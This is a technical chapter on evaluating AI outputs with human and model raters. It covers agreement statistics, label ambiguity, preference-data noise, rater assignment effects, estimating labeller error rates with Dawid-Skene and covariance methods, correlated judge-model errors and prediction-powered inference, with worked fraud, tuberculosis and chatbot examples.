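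Here $a$ and $b$ are the shares of cases that the two raters flag. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two fraud investigators each review the same 1,000 payments and agree on 95% of them.

| | Each flags half | Each flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 475 | 25 |
| Only one flags | 50 | 50 |
| Neither flags | 475 | 925 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
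| Chance agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Two investigators who each flag 5% of payments can agree on 95% of all payments even when a payment flagged by one has only an even chance of being flagged by the other. Most of their agreement is on payments that neither found suspicious. Kappa can seem too low when prevalence is low, so it helps to publish the counts with it.

Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters, missing ratings and degrees of disagreement. It is

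$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. For yes-or-no labels, a disagreement counts as 1 and an agreement as 0, and alpha is also about 0.47 in the right-hand column. On a five-point scale, the evaluator can count "much better" against "slightly better" as a smaller disagreement than "much better" against "much worse".

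*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows why raw agreement alone can mislead. Two people judged whether AI agents had followed a written policy in 120 simulated customer-service conversations, and they agreed on only 65.0% of them. They then met, decided to judge only the final state and ignore mistakes the agent had corrected, and labelled the conversations again. Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa stayed at 0.306. Both raters now answered "compliant" more often, and the two figures imply that they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. The new rule changed their answers but did not make them much better at agreeing on which conversations broke the policy.

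### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement also caps the score that a model can reach. Suppose annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers. On half the pairs, 90% of people prefer the same answer, and on the other half 60% do. If $p$ is the share who prefer the more popular answer, two random raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so on average they agree

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^2 + 0.1^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6^2 + 0.4^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.82 + 0.52) = 67\%$$

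of the time. A model that always picks the more popular answer matches a single rater's label with probability $p$, which averages 75%. No model can do better in the long run unless it has information about who gave each label. If a model scored 80% on a large test set of this kind, the evaluator should check whether it had seen the test labels or learned to recognise individual annotators.

This model would beat the 67% agreement between people without being a better judge, because it predicts the most common opinion while each person gives their own. Its score also depends on how the evaluator combines the votes. Against the majority of three raters, it would score 81%.

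With several ratings per item, the evaluator can estimate the ceiling directly. Some researchers infer it from pairwise agreement instead. *TripScore* (2025), a project on scoring travel plans, assumes that each item has one true label among $K$ options and that every rater finds it with the same probability $r$, with errors spread evenly over the other options. Pairwise agreement $A$ then gives

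$$r = \frac{1 + \sqrt{(K-1)(KA - 1)}}{K}$$

With three options and 71.7% agreement, the formula estimates that a typical rater matches the hidden truth 83.9% of the time. A model that matched individual raters 60.3% of the time would match the truth 68.9% of the time. But the formula assumes that every pair is equally hard, so in the example with 67% agreement it gives a ceiling of 79%, which is four points too high. And if people disagree because they hold different views, there is no hidden truth for $r$ to measure.

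### Forced choices and response sets

Most rating tasks require one answer per item, even when a rater considers two reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how this affects the choice of a judge model, a language model that rates outputs in place of people. They compare this forced choice with response sets, in which a rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

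Suppose raters must label each of two comments "toxic" or "not toxic". For comment A, 40% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable and 60% think only "not toxic" is. For comment B, 20% accept only "toxic", 40% accept only "not toxic", and 40% accept either and split evenly when they have to choose. Both comments are therefore labeled "toxic" by 40% of raters, but 60% would accept "toxic" for B, compared with 40% for A. A filter that removes comments if at least half of raters would accept "toxic" should remove B and keep A, but the forced choices can't be used to distinguish them.

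Guerdan and colleagues express this as a chain of three parts:

$$O = F\,(E\,\theta^*)$$

The vector $\theta^*$ contains the shares of raters who would give each response set if they were careful. The matrix $E$ contains the chances that a slip turns one set into another, and $F$ the chances that a rater with a given set picks each option. The result, $O$, is the distribution of forced choices. For comment B, if nobody slips, $E$ drops out and

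$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.4 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Forced-choice data give only $O$, and infinitely many combinations of the other parts can produce the same $O$. Collecting more votes of the same kind therefore cannot recover $\theta^*$. The model separates careless slips from arbitrary picks between acceptable options, but it doesn't separate ambiguity from differences of view, both of which shape $\theta^*$. It also assumes that slips and picks follow the same pattern for all raters. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, one group tended to choose "toxic" when in doubt and another did not.

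When several options are acceptable, a judge model may choose among them differently from people. It can then disagree with their forced choices while accepting the same options, or agree with them for the wrong reasons. Evaluators usually select the judge with the highest forced-choice agreement, which may be a poor one. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that this method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, which record every option a rater finds acceptable.

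An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gave the loss as 34%, based on an experiment in which five commercial models rated toxicity on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments. The current figure, 31%, is a maximum rather than a typical loss.

It also depends on simulated human answers. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a rate at which raters who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. For comment B, 60 of every 100 raters picked "not toxic" and 20 of those 60 would also have accepted "toxic", so the rate is one in three. They varied the rate over the range they had measured in judge models, which on one task ran from 0.1 to 0.53. The usual method did worse as the assumed rate rose. The size of the loss in practice depends on whether people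 accept second options as readily as the models do, which is still unknown.

The easiest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Where this isn't possible, evaluators can collect response sets. Evaluators who already have a large set of forced choices can collect both kinds of answer for about 100 items and estimate $F$ from those, which worked almost as well in the simulations.

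Evaluators may also want to give credit for any acceptable answer. Suppose a model matches the single recorded label on 75% of items, and a check of a random sample suggests that 20% of items have two acceptable answers. Guerdan and colleagues' 2024 paper uses this kind of partial knowledge to calculate a range. Here, the model's share of acceptable answers lies between 75% and 95%, because its apparent mistakes could include none of those items, all of them, or any number in between. If the evaluator can identify the items and finds that they account for only 8 of the 25 percentage points of apparent mistakes, the upper limit falls to 83%. The paper suggests identifying them by low agreement among raters, but this also excuses the model's mistakes on items where the raters were merely careless.

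### Agreement and noise in preference data

Published agreement figures for reward-model data need the same care. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, had three annotators choose among four labels for each comparison. All three agreed on 39.2% of items, which the paper calls a high level of consistency. Uniform guessing would produce 6.25%, less than a sixth of that. Including partial agreements, the average agreement between two annotators was about 57%. With a chance rate of 25%, that gives a kappa-style coefficient of 0.42. If some labels were more common than others, the chance rate would be higher and the coefficient lower.

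Annotators' stated confidence is a weak guide to whether others will agree with them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset from Nvidia, to test whether strong preferences from some annotators predicted the choice of a held-out annotator. Agreement was only 3.65 percentage points higher for the strong preferences. In the small repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people agreed with themselves about 15 points more often when their preferences were strong. People may know how firmly they hold a preference without knowing how widely others share it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* then tested models only on the "much better" comparisons, which gives cleaner labels but shows little about how the models handle close calls.

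Raters can disagree on individual ratings and still produce the same training labels. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had four judge models rate legal answers on several qualities, then used the combined ratings to form pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Kappa was lower for faithfulness to the sources than for the other qualities, even though raw agreement on faithfulness was 84.3%. Yet when the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the separate judges' ratings, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer and 1.2% reversed. Evaluators should therefore also measure agreement on the final training labels. In this study, all the raters were language models, which may share mistakes.

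Some researchers estimate label noise without relabeling the data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's high-confidence predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share flagged as noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
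| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These percentages measure how often a model disagreed with the labels. Nobody checked the flagged cases against a known truth, so the table is not evidence that nearly half of the SHP labels are wrong. A model will flag correct labels when it misses something subtle, and it will not flag labels that reflect a bias it has learned from the data. Pan and colleagues also score each answer separately, whereas the labels in HH-RLHF and SHP come from comparisons, in which a good answer can lose to a better one. Part of the apparent noise may therefore come from ignoring the other answer.

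The proposed remedy is to leave out roughly the flagged share of examples during training, choosing those whose labels clash with the labels of similar texts. To test it, Pan and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the training labels at random and scored the results against unflipped labels. The method worked well on these artificial mistakes. But the test cannot show whether the method also discards sincere minority preferences, which would clash with the labels of similar texts in much the same way.

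### Predicting the spread of views

A model can predict the share of people who would choose each option instead of picking a winner. Developers train it on "soft labels", such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. Scoring has to change as well, because accuracy ignores the predicted shares. In the example with 90% and 60% majorities, a model that predicts those shares and one that always predicts 100% pick the same winners, so both have an accuracy of 75%. Their average squared errors against single labels are 0.165 and 0.25, so squared error correctly favours the first model, whose predictions show which pairs are contested.

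Reward models can already represent such a split, because a score lead of 0.41 points corresponds to a 60% preference and a lead of 2.2 to 90%. But a policy that only maximizes the score will choose the more popular answer in both cases. Soft labels also reproduce any bias in the selection of raters. Guerdan and colleagues point out that these labels are a good target only if the annotators resemble the system's future users and rate without error.

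Another approach is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. A model predicts how each person would rate an item, using characteristics such as age and gender, and the evaluator decides how much weight each person gets. Suppose a minority group makes up a fifth of the population, and 90% of the group would call a remark insulting, compared with 20% of everyone else. Weighting by population gives 34% for "insulting", while giving the two groups equal weight gives 55%. With a threshold of one half, the remark is labeled insulting only under equal weighting, although the predictions are the same in both cases.

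More ratings cannot settle which weighting is right. One can argue for weighting toward the people a remark targets, since they bear the harm, or toward the whole population, since the rule applies to everyone. A company might also choose its own users. Whoever makes the choice should state it next to the score, because readers cannot interpret "agrees with people 80% of the time" without knowing which people. Group averages also hide differences within the group, and averages for small groups often rest on few raters.

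### Who rates what

The same group of truthful raters can produce very different models, depending on who rates which items. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives a simple example in which Alice is more likely than Bob to call health answers unsafe, but less likely to call political answers unsafe. If Alice has been assigned a political answer and Bob a health answer, swapping their tasks makes both answers more likely to be labeled unsafe, even though each person still rates one answer honestly.

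They tested this with recorded ratings by choosing which of each person's existing judgments a model would learn from. The assigner used past ratings to predict who would rate an item high or low, but could not see the current ratings. Each person's workload and the number of raters per item stayed fixed, as did the demographic mix in the chatbot data. In one experiment with 104 people, models trained under assignments steered by these predictions flagged 72% of new chatbot responses as unsafe, compared with 16% when assignments ignored past ratings.

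The effect varied widely. On a different split of the same data, the rate rose only from 0% to 5%, and in the largest text experiment the estimated rise of 6 points was compatible with no effect. Results were steadier for ratings of road hazards in videos. Steering moved the average score by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction, which raised the share of videos flagged as highly hazardous by 12 percentage points or lowered it by 9. When the researchers shuffled the records of which past videos each person had rated unusually high or low, the gap between the upward and downward models nearly disappeared, so the assigner's influence came from knowing which raters disagreed about which videos.

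Using a rule that ignored ratings to set half of the video assignments reduced the gap from 7.0 points to 2.8 without losing any ratings. Requiring each person to rate a set number of videos of each kind also helped, but a similar rule showed no clear benefit on the chatbot data. Assignment matters even when nobody is steering it. In the largest text experiment, models trained under different neutral assignments disagreed with one another on 13% of decisions on average. Counting how many people from each group took part would not reveal any of these effects, so the label record should include the rule that matched raters to items.

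### When one standard should decide

Some questions have an authority that can settle them. Whether an incident was a burglary depends on the law, and whether a cardholder authorised a payment is a fact, even if nobody can establish it. If two officers classify the same break-in differently, the police force should find out who applied the definition correctly, or clarify the definition if both readings fit, rather than train its model on a compromise. Similarly, a pharmacist's answer about a chatbot's drug dose claim should outweigh any number of votes from people who can't check the claim.

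A common standard can also improve training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models did substantially better on every benchmark tested when their preference data were verified and followed clear annotation rules. The paper also raises the question of whether one reward model can capture the full range of human preferences. We can't answer that from the benchmark results, because reward-model benchmarks generally mark one answer as correct.

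People who adopt a standard may still be unable to apply it. In Im's study, the two annotators met to resolve their remaining disagreements and wrote down a justification for each final label. None of the four automatic evaluators matched those labels more often than a rule that called every conversation compliant. The rule matched an estimated 68.8% of the labels, and the evaluators matched between 59.5% and 67.2%. The annotators had also agreed least on policy compliance. The evaluators may have been poor, or the labels may have depended too much on how two people decided close cases. Im kept the original labels alongside the final ones, so others can check how much the results depend on the adjudication.

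Raters can agree perfectly on a label that lacks content validity. If the instructions define a derogatory comment as one that contains a word from a list, careful raters will reach a kappa of 1 while missing insults that use ordinary words and flagging harmless uses of the listed ones. An evaluator who wants a single standard therefore has to justify the standard as well as show that people can follow it.

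For reward models, it is often best to judge different qualities of a response separately. Annotators can judge factual accuracy and compliance with the developer's safety rules against fixed criteria, with experts settling disputes. For tone, length or the balance of a political answer, the developer can keep the individual votes, along with whatever the raters agreed to disclose about themselves. This preserves information that can't be recovered from a majority label, and the developer can still compute the majority later.

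## Estimate error rates from several imperfect labellers

Statistics such as kappa measure agreement between labellers rather than their accuracy. But with enough labellers and a strong assumption about their mistakes, an evaluator can estimate each labeller's accuracy without knowing the true answer to any case. The labellers can be people, medical tests, classifiers or judge models. Each case must have one true answer, so the approach does not suit the disputed concepts of the previous section.

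Suppose half of a set of payments are fraudulent, and investigators A and B are each right 90% of the time on both kinds of payment. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of payments, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If each were right only 60% of the time, they would agree on 52%. Agreement between two labellers is therefore some evidence of accuracy, but it isn't enough to work out how accurate each one is. If A were always right and B were right 82% of the time on both kinds, the pattern of answers would be the same as when both are right 90% of the time. In either case, both flag 41% of payments, neither flags another 41%, and each flags 9% alone.

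### Counting knowns and unknowns

Two labellers who answer yes or no can produce four combinations of answers. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 1, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: the prevalence and each labeller's recall and specificity. In general, $R$ labellers in one population give $2^R - 1$ independent frequencies for $2R + 1$ unknowns.

| Design | Frequencies | Unknowns |
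|---|---|---|
| Two labellers, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two labellers, two populations | 6 | 6 (a second prevalence, same error rates) |
| Three labellers, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four labellers, one population | 15 | 9 |

This count assumes that each labeller has the same recall and specificity throughout the data. It also assumes that most labellers do better than chance. This is needed because swapping the names "fraud" and "genuine" turns every solution into another that fits equally well, with a prevalence of 99% instead of 1% and labellers who are nearly always wrong. Most importantly, the labellers' errors must be independent given the truth. Among fraudulent payments, knowing that A missed one must not change the chance that B missed it too, and the same must hold for false alarms on genuine payments.

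The assumption that labellers err independently easily fails, because some frauds are better hidden than others and every investigator is likely to miss those. If the evaluator allows each pair of labellers to share mistakes, with one extra unknown per pair for positive cases and one for negative cases, three labellers leave 13 unknowns and only 7 frequencies to estimate them from. At least five labellers are needed to have as many frequencies as unknowns (31 of each), and even then the solution may not be unique. *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I* (Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian, 2010) describes models with such terms and notes that each added layer of dependence makes the error rates harder to estimate.

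Outside knowledge reduces the number of labellers needed. Donmez and colleagues show that if the prevalence is known, the accuracy of a single classifier can be estimated, provided it is equally accurate on positive and negative cases. If 10% of payments are fraudulent and the classifier flags 26% of all payments, its accuracy must be 80%, because flagging 80% of the fraudulent payments and 20% of the rest adds up to 26%. But if it flags only 5%, the same calculation gives an impossible accuracy of 106%. Fraud classifiers usually have a much higher specificity than recall, so this method rarely suits them.

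### Two tests in two populations

In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) solved the case of two labellers and two populations. They compared the Tine test, then a new skin test for tuberculosis, with the standard Mantoux test. One population came from a school district, where tuberculosis was rare, and the other from a sanatorium, where it was common.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
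|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

An evaluator who took the Mantoux result as the truth would conclude that the Tine test missed 4 of 18 cases (22%) in the school district but only 31 of 918 (3.4%) in the sanatorium. Hui and Walter's method estimates a single miss rate of 3.1% for both places. It also estimates that the Mantoux test has a false positive rate of 0.7%, which amounts to about four false positives among the roughly 540 people in the district who are free of tuberculosis. Those false positives are counted among the 18 supposed cases, so the Tine test's correct negative results for them are counted as misses. Walter and Irwig warn more generally that assuming a senior clinician never errs biases the estimated error rates of everyone else.

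The method works because the prevalences differ (an estimated 2.7% and 71.7%). If they were equal, the second population would only repeat the information in the first. The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, although sanatorium patients may have more advanced disease than schoolchildren. With six frequencies and six unknowns, the model can reproduce the table exactly, so the good fit is not evidence for this assumption or for independence.

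Hui and Walter checked their estimates against 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of these cases and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. This supports the estimates for missed cases, but the patients came from the study that supplied the sanatorium data, and the check does not cover false positives. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable when tests work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests on the arm.

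For card fraud, the two labellers could be an investigator and the cardholder, and the populations could be payments from new and long-standing customers. An investigator looks at patterns in the account, while a cardholder remembers what they bought, so their mistakes may be fairly independent, although both could overlook small payments.

### The Dawid-Skene model

With three or more labellers, one population can be enough. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known model of this kind to estimate errors in patient records, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Its unknowns are $\pi_k$, the share of items that truly belong to class $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,l}$, the chance that labeller $j$ gives label $l$ to an item of class $k$. With two classes, the $\theta$ values are each labeller's recall and specificity and their complements. With more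 classes, they also show which ones a labeller tends to confuse.

If $y_{ij}$ is the label that labeller $j$ gave to item $i$, then the probability of all the recorded labels, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) write it in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, is

$$\Pr(y \mid \theta, \pi) = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

The last product contains the independence assumption, since it multiplies the labellers' chances together. The evaluator looks for the values of $\pi$ and $\theta$ that make this probability as large as possible. If they knew the true classes, they could simply count each labeller's mistakes, and if they knew the error rates, they could infer the classes. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

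1. Guess the probability that each item belongs to each class, usually from the share of votes.
2. Use these probabilities as weights to calculate the prevalence and the error rates. An item with a 67% chance of being fraud counts as 0.67 of a fraud and 0.33 of a genuine payment.
3. Use the new rates to recalculate the probabilities for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

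Suppose that after some rounds the estimated prevalence is 10%. A, B and C have recalls of 90%, 80% and 60%, and specificities of 95%, 90% and 90%. If A and B flag a payment and C does not, step 3 gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 88\%$$

as the probability of fraud. If B and C flag it and A does not, the figure is only 36%. A majority vote would call both payments fraudulent, whereas the model gives more weight to A, whose answers have fitted the overall pattern better.

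The algorithm improves the fit at every round but may not reach the best solution, so the starting guess matters. Pullin and colleagues warn that it also often estimates an error rate of exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by using a weak prior assumption that labellers are right 60% of the time, which carries about as much weight as eight ratings.

*Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) tested the idea on ten systems that had classified 16,758 examples for a 2011 competition. Estimates made without expert labels correlated strongly with the expert-based scores on three of four measures. A simpler method, which scored each system against labels drawn at random from all ten, usually did as well as the EM algorithm. The correlation could be high even if every estimate were ten points too high, so these results support using the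 methods to compare systems more than they support the accuracy figures.

### A worked example with covariances

A different calculation makes it easier to see what happens when independence fails. The truth $Y$ and labeller $i$'s answer $f_i$ are each coded as $+1$ for positive and $-1$ for negative. The covariance of two labellers' answers is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

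A labeller with recall $\psi_i$ and specificity $\eta_i$ gives an average answer of $2\psi_i - 1$ on positive items and $1 - 2\eta_i$ on negative ones. One expression covers both:

$$E[f_i \mid Y] = (\psi_i - \eta_i) + (2\pi_i - 1)\,Y, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\psi_i + \eta_i}{2}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Any covariance splits into a part within the true classes and a part between them:

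$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j) = E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j \mid Y)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[f_i \mid Y],\, E[f_j \mid Y]\big)$$

If errors are independent given the truth, the part within classes is zero. The other part is $(2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)$ times the variance of $Y$. That variance is $1 - b^2$, where $b$ is the share of positive items minus the share of negative ones. This gives the formula that Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) prove in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*:

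$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j) = (2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)(1 - b^2)$$

Suppose the classes are balanced, so $b = 0$, and the covariances are 0.48 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 0.36 for B and C. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third cancels B and C:

$$(2\pi_A - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.48}{0.36} = 0.64$$

So $2\pi_A - 1 = 0.8$ and A's balanced accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and for C. The negative square root gives the mirror-image solution again, which the evaluator rules out by assuming that most labellers beat chance.

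Now let B and C share some mistakes while keeping their accuracy of 80%. Instead of both being wrong on 4% of items, they are both wrong on 10%, and their covariance rises from 0.36 to 0.60. A's covariances with them do not change. The calculation becomes

$$(2\pi_A - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.48}{0.60} = 0.384, \qquad (2\pi_B - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.60}{0.48} = 0.60$$

This puts the estimated accuracy of A at 81%, and of B and C at 89%. A, the best labeller, now looks like the worst, because the formula treats the extra agreement between B and C as a sign of accuracy.

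Adding D, an independent labeller with an accuracy of 80%, lets us detect that some pair shares errors, but not which pair. If all four labellers made errors independently, the covariance of A and D times that of B and C would equal the covariance of A and B times that of C and D. Here the products are 0.288 and 0.173, so some pair must share errors. But that pair could be A and D. B and C would then really be 89% accurate, A 81% and D 73%, and we would observe the same six covariances. Choosing between these explanations takes more labellers or some outside knowledge.

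Parisi and colleagues designed their method for larger groups, where it ranks the labellers by their entries in the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix and weights their votes by the same entries. They show that it can resist a small "cartel" of labellers who work together towards a wrong target. Estimating accuracy levels requires knowing the prevalence, although ranking the labellers does not. If only 10% of items were positive, the three original covariances would shrink to 0.17, 0.17 and 0.13, and an evaluator who assumed balanced classes would estimate A's accuracy at 74% instead of 90%. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies a later version of the method to particle collisions, again assuming conditional independence.

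### Judge models make the same mistakes

B and C's errors in the example have a correlation of about 0.38. Real judge models can be at least as close. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

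$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.2$$

Adding more judges with this correlation could not raise the figure above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The figure describes how much averaging reduces random variation in the judges' errors, and doesn't mean that two judges could replace the nine.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, a rate that would be almost impossible if their errors were independent. Some of those errors may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences that divided the human annotators. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number of judges was only 2.7. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average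 correlation to 0.46.

The Dawid-Skene model did not recover the lost information. Its combined labels were right on 70.7% of these items, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote and 71.8% for the best single judge. On a different task, it beat the majority vote by 0.8 points but was still less accurate than the best judge. An evaluator without reference labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

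Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on preference data. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on 400 pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

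These figures show how far agreement can mislead. Suppose the three judges are equally accurate and the order of the answers doesn't affect them. If each has an error rate $e$ and the errors have a correlation $\rho$, the covariance of two judges' answers is

$$(1 - 2e)^2 + 4\rho\, e(1 - e)$$

The covariance method assumes that the second term is zero. For RewardBench the sum is 0.87, so the method would estimate the judges' accuracy at about 97% instead of 92%. For PKU-SafeRLHF the sum is 0.67, and the estimate would be about 91% instead of 71%. Both estimates are too high, and the error is larger on the dataset where the judges were less accurate. Some of the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF may come from questionable reference labels, but agreement among the judges can't show whether it does.

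Shared errors also make comparisons look more certain than they are. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, ten weaker judges voted on panels of 100 pairs. For 28% of panels, counting every vote as a separate observation gave a statistically significant result, while counting each pair once did not. Mixing strong and weak judges reduced shared errors, since the average error correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three frontier models above (91.5% versus 93.3%).

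### Correcting a judge with a small trusted sample

Once people have checked some items, an evaluator can measure mistakes directly instead of inferring them from agreement between labellers. The simplest way to use the checks, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), combines a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. The evaluator measures the judge's bias on the checked items and subtracts it from the judge's result on all items.

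Suppose a judge model flags 12% of 50,000 chatbot answers as unsafe. People check 400 answers chosen at random and flag 9% of them, while the judge flags 13% of the same 400. The judge's rate is therefore four points too high on the sample, and the corrected estimate is $12\% - 4\% = 8\%$. In the notation of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026),

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

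where $\hat p$ is the judge's rate on the large set, $m$ is the number of checked items, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the person's labels. On average this gives the rate that people would have found, whatever kinds of mistakes the judge makes, as long as the checked items are a random sample of the same material. It does not require independent errors or even a good judge.

A poor judge does make the estimate less precise. Its variance is approximately

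$$\frac{\hat p(1 - \hat p)}{n} + \frac{d - (\hat Y\text{ rate} - Y\text{ rate})^2}{m}$$

where $n$ is the size of the large set, $d$ is the share of checked items on which judge and person disagree, and the two rates come from the checked sample. With 50,000 items the first term hardly matters. The rates of 13% and 9% are compatible with very different numbers of disagreements, because false alarms and misses partly cancel.

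| Evidence | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge plus 400 checks, 16 disagreements | 8% | ±1.9 points |
| Judge plus 400 checks, 28 disagreements | 8% | ±2.6 points |
| Judge plus 400 checks, 48 disagreements | 8% | ±3.4 points |
| The 400 human labels alone | 9% | ±2.8 points |

With more than about 33 disagreements, the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

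The savings in human labels are often modest. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's preferences matched people's on 68.34% of about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers. At that rate of agreement, for a chatbot that wins about half its comparisons and a judge that errs equally in both directions, the plain correction would give an estimate with about 27% more variance than the human labels alone. With the best weighting, the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 13%. Kohli credits Dorner and colleagues with a 2025 proof that no correction of this kind can save more than half of the trusted labels if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

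The same method can estimate a classifier's accuracy, which is the average of a variable that is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. Precision and recall are ratios, so the evaluator has to estimate the numerator and denominator separately. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search engines, where people label single documents but the score applies to the whole list of results for a query.

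### Using several classifiers and past labels

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes semi-supervised model evaluation, which combines several classifiers' scores with a small labelled set. Prediction-powered inference with a single judge does not use the joint information in those scores. The method estimates how the scores are distributed among positive items and among negative items. Labelled items keep their known class, and an EM algorithm assigns class probabilities to the rest, as in the Dawid-Skene model. The evaluator can then repeatedly draw labels for the unlabelled items from these probabilities, measure each classifier's performance on each draw, and average the results.

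Dawid and Skene's model uses only each labeller's final answer, whereas this model uses the full score, so a payment rated at 51% counts differently from one rated at 99%. It also models the scores jointly, which allows for classifiers that tend to err on the same items. In tests on health records, online comments, molecules and news, with 20, 50 or 100 labelled items and 1,000 unlabelled ones, its estimates had 5.1 times less error than those from the labelled items alone and 2.4 times less than those from the next best method. The improvement over labels alone is partly due to the imprecision of estimates from as few as 20 labels. With 20 labels, the standard error for a classifier that is right 80% of the time is nine percentage points.

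The gain comes with a weaker guarantee because the inferred labels depend on the classifiers' own scores. If all the classifiers give high scores to the same kind of harmless item, the model may treat those items as positive, and a few labelled examples may not be enough to outweigh hundreds of unlabelled ones. Prediction-powered inference gives wider margins of error in such cases, but these scoring errors do not bias its estimate.

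Companies that evaluate one model after another can also reuse trusted labels from earlier rounds. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates each labeller's recall and specificity from past expert labels and applies these estimates to new data that no expert has seen. In the paper's data, seven labellers' agreement with the experts ranged from below 40% to above 80%. The method assumes that each labeller's recall and specificity stay the same on the new data and that labellers err independently. If a new chatbot makes subtler mistakes, every labeller's recall could fall, and the old labels wouldn't show the drop.

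### When errors follow the pattern under study

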